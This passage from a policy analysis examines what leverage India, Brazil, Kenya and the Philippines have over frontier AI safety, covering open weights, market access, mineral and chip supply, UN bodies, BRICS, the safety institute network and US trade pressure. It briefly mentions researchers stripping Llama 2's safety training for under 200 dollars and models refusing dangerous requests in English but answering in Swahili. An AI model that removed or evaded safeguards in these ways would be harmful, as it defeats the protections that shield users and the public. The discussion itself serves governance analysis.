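Some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which lets anyone with the right skills train the model further. Abungu, Malonza and Adan feared that developers in India or Singapore might use such weights to produce a powerful, badly aligned version of a frontier model. In a 2023 index, India ranked second for AI talent, after the United States, and Singapore ranked fourth.

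Their technical example was Vicuna, which American researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. But more careful tests showed that such imitation models copied ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. Another model, Orca, did better by learning from a larger model's explanations as well as its answers.

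The researchers wanted anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. If the assessment found a severe risk, or great uncertainty about it, the developer would need approval before release. They saw a precedent in cybersecurity laws such as Kenya's, which already require fairly small organisations to report incidents.

Asian developers have since become much more capable. In 2025, India's Sarvam AI built a model on top of one from France's Mistral, and in February 2026 it presented models it had trained from scratch. Singapore's national programme has adapted Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asian languages. These projects help people use AI in their own languages, and nothing suggests that they have created a catastrophic risk.

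The danger is also less specific to India than the paper implies. In 2023 another group of researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars. A person in almost any country could afford that, and an Indian law would bind only people within India's jurisdiction. But making a model more capable takes more skill and computing power than removing its safety training, and the companies that can do it are easier to find. A legislature would have real authority over the ones based in its own country. Such rules would mainly burden domestic companies, which India's government and Kenya's Senate committee want to avoid.

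Talent is much less useful for bargaining with foreign companies. Stopping engineers from leaving would restrict their freedom, and American companies could still employ them remotely. A government could instead pay some of them to test foreign models. India's AI Safety Institute works with universities, so it has access to researchers without hiring them all, but it would still have to compete with frontier companies' salaries.

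### Access to large markets

The Grok blocks in Southeast Asia and Brazil's order against Meta suggest that frontier companies care about access to these markets. India has the most leverage of the four countries. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there.

Most of those users bring in little money. In 2025 OpenAI introduced an Indian subscription for 399 rupees a month, less than five dollars, and a few months later gave it away for a year. Losing India would cost the company much less in current revenue than its number of Indian users suggests. But the giveaway also shows how much OpenAI wants these people as future customers, and a ban would leave them to competitors that accepted India's terms.

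So far governments have used this leverage only against visible harms. A demand for tests of dangerous capabilities might succeed if it were modest. A company that already tests its model for biological weapons risks could share the results with India with little extra work. It would be much more likely to leave, or threaten to leave, if India demanded a veto over its next training run.

A ban would also harm the country that imposed it. Cutting off the best models could send Philippine outsourcing work to other countries. Some people would switch to open models, which a regulator can hardly recall. The Philippines and Kenya would be in a better position if they acted with their neighbours, but neither ASEAN nor the African Union has binding AI rules that would let them do so.

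### Minerals and chip supply

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and much of its tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. Chile and Peru supply copper for cables and power equipment. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging. None of these countries is known to have used its role in the supply chain to demand safer frontier models.

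Governments have restricted mineral exports for reasons other than AI. Indonesia's legislature passed a mining law in 2009 that led to a ban on exports of nickel ore, and foreign companies then built smelters there. Congo stopped cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise the price, and later replaced the ban with quotas. The Philippine Congress considered its own ban on raw ore exports but dropped it in June 2025.

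Indonesia could let companies keep making money by processing its nickel inside the country. Mining companies and smelters would have no similar way to profit from an AI safety demand. AI also uses only a small part of the world's cobalt and copper, so restricting them would hurt makers of batteries and cables long before it changed anything at OpenAI. Miners would lose income, and buyers would look for other suppliers.

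Chip controls can be more precise. In July 2025 Malaysia's executive used an existing trade law to require permits for exports of advanced American-origin AI chips. The rule helped the United States keep chips from China, so Malaysia was enforcing American priorities more than putting pressure on American companies. India also moved closer to the United States in February 2026, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

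### Votes in international bodies

Abungu, Malonza and Adan offer better historical evidence that developing countries have influenced international rules. During the HIV epidemic, these countries argued that public health mattered more than drug patents. In 2001, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could let other companies make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision helped countries without suitable factories import these medicines. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India insisted that richer countries accept heavier obligations, and the final agreement reflected this.

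The medicines case differs from frontier AI because developing countries wanted permission to act themselves, and several had companies that could make the drugs. A treaty on frontier AI would have to make American and Chinese companies act, so it would need at least some cooperation from the American and Chinese governments.

Influence could also weaken the rules. The three researchers warned that governments might come to see highly capable AI as crucial for development and then oppose strict international rules. They wanted these governments included in negotiations early, with good information about the risks. Otherwise, they thought, suspicion could leave any agreement with little support.

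Most of this influence belongs to the executive, which votes at the UN and negotiates treaties. A treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate in the Philippines and from Congress in Brazil. India's government can ratify one without a vote in Parliament, though it may need legislation to carry it out. A legislature can therefore block an agreement more easily than it can start one.

#### The New Delhi summit

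In November 2023, Brazil, India, Kenya and the Philippines signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or through misuse, and it raised problems of control. The four governments had recognized these dangers before most of the bills in their legislatures existed.

All four also endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which India hosted in New Delhi that February. The declaration expresses much less concern about AI and does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. Its section on security recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and notes the importance of understanding AI's "potential security aspects". The other sections deal mainly with affordable access, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic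 growth.

The declaration takes note of a charter for spreading access to AI, a library of successful uses and a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, all of them voluntary. Its signatories include the United States and China, and one or both might not have signed a more demanding text. According to Fortune (2026), 88 countries and organisations adopted the declaration at first. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

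Fortune reports that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, but some left with mixed feelings. India did obtain voluntary commitments from frontier companies to share information about how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could reveal safety failures that English tests miss. The companies did not promise India any control over the models they train or release.

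The New Delhi declaration, when compared with the Bletchley one, supports the researchers' fear about the development argument. But the hosts' choice of subject probably mattered too, since Britain had called a meeting about frontier safety and India wanted to talk about AI's benefits. So a government can sign both declarations without having changed its mind about catastrophe.

#### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

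Global South countries have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members include Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee that drafted India's guidelines, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

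The panel presented a preliminary report when the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. In a preview of the meeting, UN News asked whether AI could benefit everyone without "catastrophic harm". Global Issues (2026) republished the article as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*.

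Speakers in Geneva addressed extreme risks, but also many other subjects. Guterres spoke of protecting children and of the billions of people without access to AI. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, discussed sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that representatives of governments, companies and universities emphasized the digital divide, technical cooperation and human rights.

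Two civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a joint statement asking for an approach to AI led by the Global South. They wanted development based on rights, respect for environmental limits and justice between generations. Concern for future generations could support action to prevent extinction, but their summary does not mention extinction.

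At the UN, these countries have shown that they can create an institution even when the United States objects. That gives them no power over AI laboratories, because the panel can only assess evidence and the Dialogue can only discuss it. Still, a legislator in Manila who wants to defend a clause on loss of control can now cite a panel that the General Assembly appointed, which may persuade colleagues who distrust American companies or foreign charities.

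#### What BRICS has asked for

BRICS governments have focused on access to AI and a larger role in decisions about it. In July 2025, their leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance and stressed its importance in the main declaration of their Rio de Janeiro summit (BRICS, 2025). According to D'Auria, writing for the group's Brazilian presidency, they insisted that every country, whatever its level of development, has the right to develop, use and benefit from AI.

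The group's foreign ministers took a similar position in May 2026. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that they emphasized AI's benefits for growth and wanted international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. In September, the leaders recognized AI's "immense opportunities", according to Zhang's (2026) *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. News summaries of long declarations can leave out warnings, so they show what BRICS emphasizes more reliably than what it omits.

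In El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders ask for greater representation of developing countries, especially those of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in global decisions, not only those about AI. Greater representation would help these countries raise catastrophic risk, but they might also use it to oppose limits on training powerful models. India and Brazil would probably resist any rule that let existing frontier companies continue while stopping everyone else from catching up.

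China's membership makes BRICS more relevant to frontier AI than a group of countries that only import it. Brazil and India could ask China to have its companies test open models before releasing them. They could instead ask for cheaper access to the models, which China could grant more easily. Kenya and the Philippines are not members, so their legislators would have even less influence over the group's choice.

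#### The network of safety institutes

Kenya belongs to a smaller and more technical forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became a founding member in November 2024 and was the only African country to do so. The other founding members were the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the European Union. India, Brazil and the Philippines were not founding members, though India announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025.

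The network's members compare methods and run joint tests. In 2025 Singapore led a joint test of how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Such tests can help Kenyans directly, since a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, which now refers to the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI.

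Membership in the network does not entitle Kenya to inspect an unreleased model. The British and American institutes have had early access mainly because companies agreed to give it to them. Kenya's membership also belongs to its executive, and the AI bill in the Senate would not guarantee a seat on its advisory committee to anyone who does this kind of testing. Parliament could guarantee one at little cost, or give the Commissioner a budget for evaluations. The Commissioner could then use the network's findings in decisions about systems that Kenyan companies want to buy.

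### American pressure on digital laws

The United States can also influence what these legislatures write. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. He also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to those countries. A country that wanted to regulate frontier AI could lose access to the hardware it needs to build its own models.

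India's Parliament abolished a 6% digital tax on foreign companies' online advertising from April 2025, while the government was in trade talks with Washington. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to address barriers to digital trade and to increase trade in GPUs. India wanted a deal for its own reasons, including lower tariffs on its exports, so the tax change was part of a bargain as well as a response to a threat.

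Brazil has faced more open pressure from the United States. In July 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 50% on Brazilian goods and complained, among other things, about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Days later his trade representative opened an investigation into Brazil's practices in areas including digital trade and electronic payments. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. The investigation rests on a different law, so it could still lead to tariffs despite the ruling.

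According to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026), BRICS leaders jointly raised serious concerns about unilateral tariffs and other trade barriers, which they said distort trade and conflict with World Trade Organization rules. A joint complaint takes little effort, however, and does not compensate a Brazilian exporter who loses American customers.

These disputes were mostly about taxes, payments and social media, but they may make legislators more cautious about regulating AI. For example, a Brazilian deputy who has watched coffee growers face tariffs over court orders may hesitate to give ANPD stronger powers over OpenAI. The disputes do not show that the United States has made any of the four countries drop a clause on catastrophic AI risk, and few such clauses exist.

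Trade agreements can directly limit AI laws. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not demand a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software. Regulators can still ask for either in a specific investigation. Mexico could therefore probably require a developer to report its test results, but a rule requiring every frontier developer to hand over its code before release would be much harder to defend.

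Legislators can reduce the risk of a trade dispute by applying the same duties to American, Chinese and domestic companies. But if a law covers only the most capable models and every company that builds them is foreign, the US government can still call it discriminatory, even if its wording is neutral.
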